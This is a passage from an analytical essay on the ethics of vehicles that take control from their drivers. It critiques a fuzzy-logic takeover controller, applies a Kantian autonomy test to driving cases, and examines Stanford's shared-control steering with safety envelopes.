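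Narayanan objects to fixed moral rules because they give a vehicle no action to take in situations its programmers did not foresee, or where every option hurts somebody. He also thinks a machine confined to such rules is not really autonomous. Learning from human data would avoid these problems, but the machine might pick up people's prejudices along with their judgements. He has the same worry about the kind of learning GenEth uses, and doubts that it can handle missing, inexact or constantly changing readings.

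His alternative is to give the vehicle a few principles that nobody would dispute, run them through a simulation, and let the vehicle learn more detailed rules from the results. He calls this "autometric", because the system generates its own training data.

The philosopher Hubert Etienne also distrusts human data but draws a different conclusion. According to Rigley's (2022) summary in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne argues that people's moral judgements are too contradictory and error-prone to teach to cars, so ethical decisions should stay with the driver.

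### Degrees of risk

In ordinary logic, the statement "this speed is high-risk" is either true or false. Fuzzy logic allows it to be partly true. A membership function gives every reading a degree between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the description does not fit at all and 1 means that it fits completely. Narayanan's function for high-risk speed is 0 up to 40 mph and 1 from 80 mph. For a speed *v* between the two, it is

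high(*v*) = (*v* − 40) / 40.

A speed of 60 mph is therefore high-risk to degree 0.5. A separate function for low risk falls from 1 to 0 over the same range, so 60 mph is also low-risk to degree 0.5.

A degree of 0.5 means that a condition is partly met, not that there is a 50% chance of a crash. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, give the example of a care robot that must not open the curtains while its user is undressed. In winter she is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but a sundress makes her fully dressed, while socks hardly count as being dressed.

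Narayanan's other two readings are risk scales that run up to 10. A distance reading of 10 means the vehicle ahead is very close, and a high lane reading means the car is near the edge of its lane.

| Reading | Low risk falls from 1 to 0 between | High risk rises from 0 to 1 between |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Lane | 8 and 9 | 7 and 8 |
| Speed (mph) | 40 and 80 | 40 and 80 |

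Narayanan chose these numbers for demonstration and leaves the real ones to vehicle designers.

### Six rules

The controller has three parts with two rules each. The right/wrong reasoner represents duty, and the good/bad reasoner consequences, including the driver's loss of autonomy. A third part combines their results. Narayanan calls it virtuous because, on his account of virtue ethics, a good controller fulfils its function by reasoning about both duty and consequences.

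| Part | Rule for leaving control | Rule for taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | If distance, lane and speed are all low-risk, taking control is wrong | If distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, taking control is right |
| Good/bad | If distance, lane and speed are all low-risk, taking control is bad | If distance, lane and speed are all high-risk, taking control is good |
| Virtuous | If taking control is wrong and bad, do not take control | If taking control is right and good, take control |

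A fuzzy rule can apply partially. Its strength is the lowest degree among its conditions, so one weak condition weakens the whole rule.

Suppose the distance reading is 8, the lane reading is 9 and the speed is 60 mph. Distance and lane are both high-risk to degree 1, and speed is high-risk to degree 0.5, so the take-control rule in each of the first two reasoners fires at 0.5. The leave-control rules do not fire, because distance and lane are both low-risk to degree 0.

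Each reasoner then converts this strength into a score from 1 to 10. The curve for "taking control is right" rises from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 7 and stays there. The program cuts the curve off at a height of 0.5 and finds the centre of gravity of the area underneath, which gives a score of about 7.5. The curve for "good" starts rising at 2 and gives about 6.7. The virtuous controller calculates a final score of about 6.5 from these two. Narayanan treats 6 or more as a reason to take control, anything below 5 as a reason to leave it with the driver, and the range between as a grey state, so here the vehicle should take over.

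This decision depends on the centre-of-gravity step, which is an engineering convention. MathWorks' *Defuzzification Methods*, part of the documentation for the Matlab software that Narayanan used, lists five built-in ways to turn a fuzzy result into one number. One picks the lowest score at which the cut-off curve reaches its full height. Using that method throughout gives the same car a final score of 1, so the driver keeps control.

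### When the risks disagree

Suppose the distance reading is 10, the lane reading is 3 and the speed is 90 mph. The car is about to hit the one ahead at high speed, but it is well inside its lane. No rule fires in either reasoner. The take-control rules require all three risks to be high, but the lane risk is zero. The leave-control rules require all three to be low, which they are not.

According to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions*, Matlab then returns the middle of the output range, 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The virtuous controller receives 5.5 from both reasoners and its own two rules fire equally, so its final score is also 5.5. That score gives no basis for deciding whether to stop a crash at 90 mph.

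The driver behind the stopped car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 31 mph, and the controller does not count speeds below 40 mph as high-risk to any degree. With these parameters, it could never recommend taking over from her either, however close she came to the stopped car.

Three readings, each with two levels of risk, make eight combinations, and Narayanan gives rules for two of them. If every set of readings were equally likely, no rule would fire for about half of them. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) lists missing rules among the structural errors that developers of fuzzy ethical systems should look for. A designer could easily add rules for the other six combinations, but each would require a decision about what matters more. Narayanan can call his principles uncontroversial because they only cover cases where all three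 readings support the same decision.

Even in those cases the controller can go wrong. A driver who pulls out at 60 mph to pass a slower car is close to it and near the edge of her lane, which matches the first set of readings. The controller would take over while she was avoiding a collision, but stay neutral if she kept driving straight towards the slower car. The Andersons left the driver in control in a similar case, the first of their six.

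The scores also change much less gradually than one would expect from fuzzy logic. With distance at 8 and lane at 9, the final score jumps from 5.5 at 40 mph to 6.4 at 41 mph, then rises only to 6.5 by 90 mph. Lowering the cut-off on a curve barely moves its centre of gravity, so a rule that fires alone gives nearly the same score whether it fires weakly or strongly. In practice the controller works much like a switch at 40 mph, and is almost as abrupt as GenEth's whole-number thresholds.

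### Where the driver's autonomy should be

Narayanan says that the good/bad rules account for how a takeover affects the driver's autonomy. But the good/bad reasoner receives only distance, lane and speed. It has no input for whether the driver has seen the hazard, is already braking, or has a reason to hurry. A sleeping driver and one about to brake get the same score if those three inputs are the same, so the controller cannot distinguish a nuisance activation from a necessary one.

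The two reasoners can't give conflicting answers either. Narayanan writes that their parameters differ, but his published table gives both the same input curves, and their rules have the same conditions. So whenever taking control is right, it is also good to the same degree. Only the curves that convert that degree into a score differ. Dyoub and Lisi argue that combining utilitarian, Kantian and virtue ethics is a flawed way to build an ethical machine, because these theories often give incompatible answers. This is a fair objection to Narayanan's ambition, but the problem doesn't arise in his controller, because it uses two labels for one judgement about risk.

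A designer could give autonomy some weight by changing the good/bad input curves so that a takeover needs a higher risk to count as good than to count as right. The gap between the two would represent the value of leaving the driver alone, but it would be the same for every driver. Assadi and Inverardi's care robot comes closer to respecting a particular person. Its user decides how much each garment counts towards being dressed and sets the threshold, and the robot also estimates her distress from signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. A car might similarly let its driver set how early it intervenes when only she is at risk, but she can't be allowed to choose a threshold that protects other people.

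### Learning from the controller's own output

Narayanan tested the controller in a simulation with no driver and no traffic. Over ten units of time, he ran the speed reading through one full cycle from 0 to 100 mph, the lane reading through two cycles and the distance reading through four. This produced 308 samples.

| Final score | Meaning | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Leave control | 227 | 73.7% |
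| 5 to 5.99 | Grey state | 20 | 6.5% |
| 6 or more | Take control | 61 | 19.8% |

These shares are weak evidence of how often a real car would be in each state. The three readings changed on a fixed schedule, and the software took fewer samples while the output was steady. That probably helps explain why the grey state is so rare here even though half of all possible readings lead to it.

He then gave the samples to NNge, a program that learns rules as ranges of values. The rule it learned for taking control requires a distance reading of at least 5, a lane reading of at least about 8 and a speed of at least 66 mph. Narayanan tells readers to ignore the rule's upper limits because they only reflect the highest values in the samples. The lower limit on speed also reflects the samples. The original rules start to apply just above 40 mph, and 66 mph is just the lowest speed at which all the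 risks rose together in the three cycles. A vehicle using the learned rule would leave control with the driver in many cases where the original controller would take it.

The learned rule for the grey state requires both reasoners to score exactly 5.5, which is the score Matlab returns when no rule applies. Narayanan interprets this state as one with mitigating circumstances, such as a low speed, but a score of 5.5 does not come from weighing any circumstances.

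The learned rules classified all 308 samples correctly, and did so again when Narayanan repeatedly held back a tenth of the data for testing. This is weak evidence for the controller, because the controller itself supplied the correct answers. The learning program also received the two reasoners' scores, from which the controller calculates its answer, so perfect accuracy shows that the program can recover a simple calculation from its inputs and intermediate results. Accuracy would have been just as high if the controller had made harmful recommendations. A small neural network was 95% accurate on held-back samples but got only 5 of the 20 grey cases right.

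Narayanan also asked which reasoner had more influence on the final score. A cluster analysis, which measures the distance between series of scores, put the final score closer to right/wrong (104) than to good/bad (138). He took this as a sign that duty counted for more, which he thought might suit vehicles. In a linear regression, however, good/bad had the larger coefficient, 0.67 compared with 0.22 for right/wrong. The regression explained 97% of the variation in the final score, but whenever both reasoners are neutral, the equation as printed gives more than 6, while the controller gives 5.5.

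Neither analysis can show whether duty or consequences mattered more, because both reasoners respond equally strongly to the same risks. The right/wrong and good/bad labels may also be mixed up. The published parameters give a right/wrong score between 7.0 and 7.7 when only its take-control rule fires, but the learned rule gives almost exactly this range for good/bad.

### Handing control back

A system that takes control must also decide when to return it. Narayanan treats this as a separate ethical question and asks when the vehicle should hand control back out of respect for the driver's autonomy, even if she does not try to take it back. This is a useful addition because most proposals for emergency intervention concentrate on the takeover.

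His answer reuses the learned rules. If the vehicle has been in the grey or take-control state and its readings now satisfy the rule for leaving control, it should hand control back to the driver. This partly protects the driver's authority, because the intervention has to end once the danger has passed.

The readings describe only the car, so the rule can return control to a driver who is unable to drive. Suppose she has lost consciousness and the system takes over as the car drifts at speed towards the vehicle ahead. It slows down, returns to the middle of the lane and opens up a gap. All three risks are now low because the system is driving well, so the rule returns control to her while she is still unconscious. The car drifts again, and the system takes over again. In a white paper for the Dutch road authority, TU Delft recommends "meaningful human control" as a basis for policy on automated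 driving, and an unconscious driver has no such control. A better rule would also require some sign that she is able to drive, such as a steady hand on the wheel, before returning control.

In 2023 Narayanan proposed two levels above the six that SAE defines. At the lower level, a vehicle would have a moral sense of when to act independently and would hand control back when morally undecided. At the higher level, it would decide without human intervention. If the grey state counts as indecision, a vehicle at the lower level would return control to its driver at 90 mph, just before the crash. Narayanan recognises this danger, as he also says that a system that makes a reasoned moral decision deserves more trust than one that hands over too late for the driver to react.

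### Connecting the ethics module to the vehicle

Narayanan keeps his ethics module separate from the driving software and describes three ways to connect them. With zero coupling, the module only produces comments on the vehicle's actions, which engineers can study afterwards. With parallel coupling, the vehicle combines the module's output with that of the driving software. With serial coupling, the driving software sends its proposed action to the module, and the vehicle may not act without the module's approval.

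Serial coupling gives the module the most power and makes its gaps the most dangerous. Suppose an ordinary emergency braking system issues a command to brake at 90 mph, and the module approves interventions only at a score of 6 or more. If the module returns a neutral score of 5.5, the car does not brake. The designers could instead let every action proceed unless the module blocks it, but then a neutral score would also let through a false activation. Someone has to choose how to treat a neutral score, and this choice could matter more than the six rules. Parallel coupling has a similar problem, because Narayanan does not say how the vehicle should combine a command to brake with a neutral score.

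Zero coupling is the most sensible choice for a controller at this stage because it cannot cause a crash, and engineers could quickly see from a log of the scores how often no rule applied. Narayanan expects that a law might one day require an ethics module, in parallel or in series, in every machine that could hurt people. Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is more cautious. She sees some benefit in trying to build robots capable of ethical behaviour, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

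### Whose principles the machine learns

Narayanan's own system weakens his case against fixed rules and human data. His six principles are themselves fixed rules chosen by a person, who also decided that speed begins to be risky at 40 mph and that a car near the edge of its lane is in danger. The simulation cannot correct these choices, because it only generates their consequences. He accepts that humans must supply the first principles and curves, and argues that limiting them to this role reduces the danger of bias. It may, but it also removes the main way to discover mistakes. An ethicist who disagreed with GenEth could enter a new case, but Narayanan's procedure has no way to enter such a correction.

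He suggests that a machine could then experiment with different curves, for example with evolutionary algorithms, which vary a design at random and keep the versions that do best. The search needs a measure of performance. If that measure is agreement with people's judgements, the search depends on human data again, and if it is the number of injuries prevented, the machine's decisions become consequentialist.

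The strongest reason to prefer his approach is its transparency. A fuzzy rule reads almost like a sentence, and anyone with the table of parameters can work out why the controller reached a score, as in the calculations above. He also applied the method to a vehicle that must choose between hitting a child and hitting an adult. In later work he generated a thousand simulated cases as training data and extended the idea to battlefield drones. More cases from the same kind of simulation would not replace outside evidence, which other researchers have not yet supplied. Assadi and Inverardi, reviewing fuzzy approaches to machine ethics in 2026, found no fully implemented and validated system for making ethical decisions.

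## A Kantian test of when stopping someone violates autonomy

Anderson and Anderson give respect for autonomy a score, like any other duty. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University think a score is the wrong way to represent it. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison because this would raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders gain one point each, a system that adds up scores must value the manager's lost autonomy at −10,001 to forbid the plan, but with one shareholder −2 would do. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should count for more when more people profit from violating it. (The objection fits a weighted sum better than GenEth, which never adds scores across duties.)

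They instead propose a yes-or-no test, drawn from deontology, of whether one person's plan blocks another's. They and the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson later applied it to driving.

### Choices as action plans

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines an action as behaviour that one can explain both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite is not an action, because only the insect's chemistry and biology explain it. Someone who holds her breath to stop her hiccups is acting, because she has a reason for doing so as well as a nervous system that causes her behaviour. An agent's reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the choice.

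Reasons apply in some circumstances and not in others, so a choice has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". Hooker and Kim call this an action plan and write it *C* ⇒ *A*. The arrow means the agent takes the conditions *C* to justify the action *A*.

The conditions must be the agent's real reasons, stated as generally as the agent holds them. Suppose an ambulance driver turns on his siren because heavy traffic is making him late for a meeting with his boss. If he would also do this to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he is in a hurry and can get away with it. The wording matters because another of Hooker and Kim's tests, the generalization principle, requires that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone with those reasons did the same. If every hurried ambulance driver used the siren, the city would crack down and nobody would get away with it. A plan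 that mentioned only late meetings with bosses would pass, because hardly anyone is in that position.

### From universal reasons to autonomy

The argument for respecting autonomy starts from the claim that a reason's validity cannot depend on who has it. Suppose Ann blocks Ben's plan for certain reasons. Ben could conceivably have the same reasons to block one of Ann's plans, and if they justify her, they would justify him. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson conclude in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021) that Ann has therefore endorsed the blocking of her own plans. This is a contradiction, because she is deciding not to do what she decides to do.

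The last step is the weakest. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022), the main published criticism of the account, describes two party guests who both want the last slice of brie. Whoever reaches the table first blocks the other's plan but wrongs nobody. Ann could accept someone else getting the cheese first without contradicting herself.

Hooker and Kim could answer that each guest's real plan is to take the slice if it is still there, and those two plans never conflict. But the verdict then depends heavily on which conditions go into a plan. A designer who wrote "if the car lets me" into every driver's plan could justify any intervention. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves conditions out of his logic for now because people can tailor them to get the verdict they want. Hooker and Kim's rule about real, general reasons guards against this if people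 apply it honestly.

### The joint autonomy principle

Hooker and Kim treat the programmer, not the machine, as the agent whose plan is under test. Call her *a*, and call the other people *b*₁ to *b*ₙ. She violates their joint autonomy if

□ P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *C*₁(*b*₁) ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ(*b*ₙ)) ∧ □ (*A*(*a*) ↪ ¬(*A*₁(*b*₁) ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ(*b*ₙ))).

| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| *C*(*a*), *A*(*a*) | The conditions of *a*'s plan hold; *a* carries out its action |
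| *C*₁(*b*₁), *A*₁(*b*₁) | The same for the first of the other people, and so on up to *b*ₙ |
| □ | It would be irrational for *a* to deny that |
| P | It is physically possible that |
| ∧ | And |
| ¬ | Not |
| *X* ↪ ¬*Y* | *X* interferes with *Y* |

*a* violates the others' autonomy if she cannot rationally deny either of two claims: that everyone's conditions could hold at once, and that her action would stop at least one of the others from acting as planned. The others' plans must also be ethical and compatible with one another.

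The principle is "joint" because of cases like a bomb thrown into a crowd. The thrower knows that he is blocking somebody's plan, but he need not believe that he is blocking any particular person's, because he doesn't know whom the bomb will hit.

In Hooker and Kim's main example, a woman decides to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and a bystander drags her back. If the road is empty, her condition is met and he has violated her autonomy. If a car is coming that she has not noticed, he has not, although he uses the same force. In the second case, his plan was to stop her if a car was coming, and that condition and hers cannot both hold. Mill reached a similar verdict about the man on the unsafe bridge by asking what the man wanted, whereas Hooker and Kim ask the narrower question of what the person had decided to do.

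The principle also protects less. In one of the Andersons' medical cases, a patient refuses a dose and does not want the machine to tell the nurses. Hooker and Kim reply that telling them does not violate her autonomy, because her wish for secrecy is a preference and not a plan. By the same reasoning, a car that brakes for a driver does not violate her autonomy if she would simply rather it didn't.

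### Unethical conduct and the problem of overkill

Hooker adds an interference principle, which holds that using force to prevent unethical behaviour does not violate autonomy, provided the force prevents nothing else. A passer-by may grab a mugger's arm, but may not tie up and gag someone who is about to falsify a tax form, because this would also stop the cheat from doing many innocent things. The joint version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) keeps the principle but changes the tax example, so that a robot locks the cheat in a closet.

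They argue that unethical behaviour has no coherent set of reasons behind it, so it is not an exercise of agency and stopping it does not violate autonomy. This is hard to accept as a description of muggers, who seem to know why they steal. Mill's harm principle permits the same interference without denying that muggers exercise agency.

The practical difficulty, which Hooker calls the problem of overkill, is that it is often impossible to stop the wrong without stopping ethical conduct too. Prison, for instance, prevents crimes but also many harmless plans. His solution relies on implied consent. A householder may tie up a burglar if the householder cannot rationally deny that the burglar would do the same to him with the roles reversed, and if consenting to this is a coherent plan. Hooker adds that the restraint might still be wrong for other reasons.

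For vehicles, the proviso about preventing nothing else is the most useful part of the account, because it distinguishes between interventions that GenEth would score alike. Holding a speeding car to the limit stops only the speeding, while halting it at the roadside also stops the journey. A car that won't start because it misclassifies a sober driver as drunk prevents a journey in which the driver would have done nothing wrong.

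### A pedestrian in front and a car behind

In Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's driving example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely. The driver can avoid the pedestrian by braking hard, but the car behind may then crash into hers. If the vehicle drives itself, the designer of its software takes the driver's place in the analysis.

The first case is braking. An injury would prevent the person in the following car from carrying out their plans. But the driver who brakes can rationally believe that the following car might stop in time, "even if this is improbable", so braking does not violate that person's autonomy.

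Next they test not braking. The pedestrian has many plans that death or serious injury would prevent, and the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian could still carry them out after being run over. The conditions can also hold together, since a person can have every reason to go to work and still be running into the road. Not braking therefore violates the pedestrian's autonomy, and the driver should brake. Kim and colleagues do not compare the expected harm, because only braking passes the test.

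The ethical question in this example is whether the driver can rationally believe that her action is compatible with the other person's plans. The answer depends on speeds, gaps and stopping distances. In an earlier version, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, note that the answer is a matter of physics and that a survey of drivers' opinions would add little. They take a different view of pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers expect this and make room, so a survey there would be relevant evidence of how dangerous it is.

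### Three drivers

The driver in that example is deciding about her own car. The three applications below, which are not in the published papers, extend the test to a designer whose car can overrule its driver.

The first driver has not seen a pedestrian ahead. Her plan is presumably to keep going if the road is clear, and the designer's rule is to brake if someone is in the road and the driver is not braking. As at the bus stop, the two conditions cannot both hold, because the road is not clear if someone is in it, so the intervention does not violate her autonomy. If she had seen the pedestrian and meant to drive on regardless, her plan would be unethical and the interference principle would allow the car to stop her. The designer doesn't need to know which case is true, which is an advantage when there is one second to decide.

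That advantage does not extend to the flying pass. A driver preparing for one has seen the stopped car and accounted for it in her plan. If the manoeuvre is safe and braking would prevent it, the intervention blocks an ethical plan.

The second driver knowingly exceeds the speed limit. If his reason is that he wants to arrive sooner and can get away with it, his plan probably fails the generalization test, because the police would respond to universal speeding with more cameras. If his reason is only to arrive sooner, the plan may pass, since most people might still save time if everyone drove faster. It must then pass Kim and colleagues' third test, which requires an agent to be able to believe rationally that his action produces at least as much total expected utility as any other ethical option. Saving two minutes at some risk to other people's lives would usually fail this test, so the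 car could hold him to the limit. The Andersons' driver on the way to hospital could pass all the tests, in which case slowing him down would violate his autonomy.

The third driver is alone on an empty mountain road and takes the bends dangerously fast because he enjoys it. He doesn't interfere with anyone else's plans, and his reasons would still hold if everyone with an empty road did the same. An account based on autonomy would presumably imply that he should be left alone. Hooker and Kim lean that way when they discuss a nursing-home patient who plans to go out while disoriented. They accept that she may have a coherent reason for taking the risk, and they hold that a rule that leads to her confinement violates her autonomy unless she has consented to it.

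But the utility test includes the driver's own welfare. If he cannot rationally believe that the thrill is worth the expected injury, his plan is unethical and so no longer counts as a plan. The car may then slow him down for his own good. This is hard paternalism, although under this account it does not interfere with his autonomy.

McDonald objects that the utility principle demands too much, because a person who asks a self-driving car to take him to buy brie could nearly always do something more useful for society. The objection also undermines the protection of autonomy, because if the shopping trip fails the utility test, it is not an ethical plan, and a car that refused to make it would not violate his autonomy. The requirement of rational belief gives people some latitude in choosing plans, since nobody can calculate what would be best for everyone. The simplest repair would be to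 drop the utility test when deciding which plans deserve protection and keep it for judging the designer's rule.

### Possible, probable and certain

The principle depends only on whether an agent can rationally believe an outcome to be possible, regardless of how probable it is. In the pedestrian example this favours braking, because failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. If the pedestrian instead had a 5% chance of jumping clear, the driver could believe that not braking might leave the pedestrian's plans intact, just as she could believe that the car behind might stop. Both options would then pass, and the choice between them would depend on the utility test.

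In most emergencies, both intervening and leaving the driver in control pass the Kantian test. The driver 26 metres behind the stopped car might still brake, so leaving her in control is compatible with everyone's plans until the last moment. Braking for her is also compatible with those plans if the lorry behind might stop. The choice then depends on expected harm, as in the consequentialist inequality. But if the car behind the braking driver certainly cannot stop and the pedestrian certainly cannot escape, both options fail. The utility test cannot be used to choose between them, because it compares only options that have passed the Kantian test.

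A driver who brakes can believe that the car behind her will stop, but a designer whose rule runs in a million cars knows that some following car will not, just as the bomb thrower knows that he will hit somebody. By the joint principle, the designer's rule to brake therefore violates autonomy. A rule never to brake does too, because some pedestrians will not escape. Kim and colleagues could reply that people who drive accept the risk of sudden stops. In their account, informed consent to a risk makes that risk one of the conditions of a person's plan. But pedestrians know that cars sometimes fail to stop, and few people would say that pedestrians have consented to that risk.

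### Does an inattentive driver have a plan?

Hooker and Kim say that interfering with someone who has not formulated a clear rationale for her action does not violate her autonomy. This seems to apply to a driver who drifts out of her lane while reading a message, since she did not choose to drift. But skilled drivers do most things without deliberating, so if autonomy protected only actions done for conscious reasons, a car could override nearly everything they do without violating their autonomy. Hooker replies that people exercise agency while carrying out a habit such as driving, as long as they chose to get behind the wheel.

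A driver's choice to drive most plausibly covers whatever serves the journey she chose. If it covered everything that follows, it would also cover drifting out of her lane. On this reading, steering her back into her lane blocks no plan of hers, but ending the trip would. The account therefore protects autonomy over ends fairly well but hardly protects control autonomy, unless driving was itself the purpose of the trip.

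McDonald doubts that a machine could apply any of this. It would need to understand rational belief, people's reasons and their psychology, which he thought in 2022 no existing system could do, and perhaps no system ever could. The technical part of that judgement may become outdated sooner than the rest. Hooker and Kim's papers already partly answer his doubt, because in their approach human programmers identify the plans and test the rules in advance, and the car only has to follow the rules that pass.

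Even so, a car has to detect whether a rule's conditions hold, and some conditions, such as "the driver has not seen the pedestrian", concern the driver's mind. Hooker points out that people are often inscrutable too, and that everyone spends a lifetime learning to guess their motives. But a car would have about a second to guess the state of mind of a driver it may never have carried before.

### Consent in the sales contract

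A manufacturer could avoid much of this guessing by asking drivers to agree to interventions when they buy the car. McDonald's strongest example challenges such agreements. He imagines a contract under which a car keeps its driver locked in unless her next planned action would bring the most benefit to the greatest number of people. She has agreed, everyone could agree to the same terms, and the arrangement maximises utility, so it passes all three tests. McDonald thinks it is plainly wrong because it treats her as a mere means to other people's benefit. Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids this, and McDonald wants machine ethics to give that formula more weight. He admits he does not know how a computer could recognise when someone is being treated as a mere means.

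Hooker and Kim's conditions for consent would rule out some contracts of this kind. In their nursing-home case, the staff must make sure the patient understands what she is agreeing to, preferably by talking to her instead of handing her a stack of papers. She must also have realistic alternatives to agreeing. A car buyer who clicks through forty pages of terms has not consented in this sense, and if every new car came with the same braking system, she would have no realistic alternative either.

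## Steering controllers that follow the driver until a collision is near

Hooker and Kim rejected weighted scores in favour of a yes-or-no test. Engineers at Stanford University combine the two in one steering controller, which sets firm limits on how the car may move and uses weights for everything else. In 2013 Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes described a version for a car with a driver. It changes the driver's steering only when it is unsafe, and then as little as possible.

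This kind of controller relies on steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The system can therefore turn the road wheels independently of the driver's command (*The virtual wheel concept for supportive steering feedback during active steering interventions*, 2014).

### The steering closest to the driver's own

A safe envelope is a set of limits on the car's motion. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) uses one envelope for stability and another for avoiding obstacles. The car has no driver, so the controller follows a planned path as closely as it can. In the version that shares control with a driver, the controller does the same with the driver's steering.

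The controller predicts how the car would move over the next few moments under different series of steering commands. It chooses the best series, carries out the first command, and repeats the calculation with new sensor readings. Engineers call this model predictive control. In simplified form, the controller must

minimise Σ *g*ᵏ(*u*ₖ − *d*)² + *V* × Σ*s*ₖ + *W* × Σ*o*ₖ

while keeping the car, at every step *k*, within its stability limit plus *s*ₖ and within the free space on the road plus *o*ₖ.

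| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d* | The driver's present steering command |
| *u*ₖ | The steering command planned for step *k* |
| *g* | A discount between 0 and 1, which makes changes later in the plan count for less |
| *s*ₖ | How far the car exceeds its stability limit at step *k* |
| *o*ₖ | How far the car leaves the free space at step *k* |
| *V*, *W* | The weights on those two excesses |

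The slack variables *s*ₖ and *o*ₖ are zero or positive. Without them, the problem would have no solution whenever the car could not stay inside both envelopes, and the controller would have no command to send. If the driver's own steering keeps the car inside both envelopes, every term is zero and she keeps full control.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres from an obstacle, and must move 1.8 metres sideways to clear it. For simplicity, we measure steering by the sideways acceleration it produces and hold that constant. She has 1.5 seconds and steers at 1.0 m/s², which would move her only 1.1 metres. She needs 1.6 m/s² to clear the obstacle, so the controller adds 0.6 m/s². If she had steered at 2.0 m/s², the controller would have added nothing.

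On a wet road, with the obstacle only 20 metres away, the driver has one second to avoid it. Steering around it now requires 3.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration, more than the stability limit of 3.0 m/s², so the outcome depends on the controller's weights.

| Stability weight *V* | Obstacle weight *W* | Steering chosen (m/s²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.6 | The car clears the obstacle but may skid |
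| 1,000 | 100 | 3.0 | The car stays stable and is 0.3 metres short of clearing the obstacle |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.5 | The car stays close to the driver's command and is 1.05 metres short |

This conflict also occurs in more realistic models. Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) simulated aggressive manoeuvres with a shared controller and found that stability and collision avoidance sometimes compete. *Collision Avoidance and Stabilization for Autonomous Vehicles in Emergency Scenarios* (Funke, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for driverless cars at the limits of their grip.

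Large weights on both envelopes give them priority over the driver's command whenever they conflict with it. But the first term still limits how far the controller may depart from that command. GenEth scored every takeover as an equal violation of autonomy, whereas here a small correction is penalized much less than a large one. This fits Ross's idea that an outweighed duty still counts.

The formula has no term for harm. A cardboard box and a child both reduce the free space, so unless the designers weight them differently, the controller will allow the same risk of skidding to avoid either one.

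### How long to wait

With a smaller discount *g*, the controller penalises later corrections less, so it postpones more of the correction. This suits a driver preparing for a flying pass, who is about to steer round the car ahead anyway. But waiting makes the eventual correction harsher. Moving 1.8 metres sideways takes a lateral acceleration of 0.9 m/s² with two seconds left and 3.6 m/s² with one. Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control*, describe the general trade-off: an earlier intervention is smoother but interferes more with the driver.

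If the next lane is free, a steering controller can often intervene later than an emergency brake. Suppose the driver behind the stopped car needs to move 2 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s². Ignoring the need to straighten up afterwards, she must start steering about 11 metres away at 50 km/h, compared with 12 metres for braking. At 100 km/h she needs 23 metres to steer round the car but 48 metres to stop. Steering therefore protects control autonomy better at high speed, although a mistaken swerve is probably more dangerous than mistaken braking.

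The choice of stability limit also affects how often the system must act against the driver. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) try to exclude only motion from which the car could not recover. They draw the boundary as an ellipse on a graph of how fast the car is turning and the angle between where it points and where it is going. On a closed course, a driver and the controller together kept an experimental car drifting without spinning. They note that ordinary electronic stability control works within a much smaller range. A wider range leaves more to the driver and gives the controller more room to avoid obstacles. In the wet-road example, a limit of 4.0 instead of 3.0 would have removed the conflict.

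### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, connect this mathematics to ethical theory. A cost function adds up the disadvantages of each possible action, as a consequentialist would. A constraint forbids an action whatever its advantages, as a deontological rule does. Their basic cost function for a driverless car is

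*J* = *C*₁ × Σ*e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ × Σ|*δ*(*j* + 1) − *δ*(*j*)|,

where *e* is the car's distance from its desired path and *δ* is the steering angle. A high *C*₁ keeps the car close to the path, while a high *C*₂ makes the steering gentle. It would be odd to add a pedestrian's life to this list as one more cost to trade against smooth steering, so Gerdes and Thornton make avoiding collisions a constraint. The car must then avoid a collision if it physically can, however abrupt the steering.

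When constraints conflict, slack variables turn them into very large penalties. The controller follows rules in ordinary driving and compares consequences only when it cannot keep every rule. Gerdes and Thornton propose giving the highest slack weight to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, the next highest to avoiding other vehicles, and the lowest to avoiding any other object.

They deliberately rank collisions rather than harm, because to predict injuries a car would need to know far more about the people and objects around it than a laser scanner can detect. They accept that this will sometimes give a worse result, since a minor injury to a pedestrian might be a smaller loss to society than severe damage to property. They also acknowledge in a footnote that a car could avoid its own collision but leave other vehicles unable to avoid theirs. They suggest addressing this through communication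 between vehicles and a suitable choice of constraints. The hay bale case needs the same attention, because the main danger there is to the driver, from the vehicle behind.

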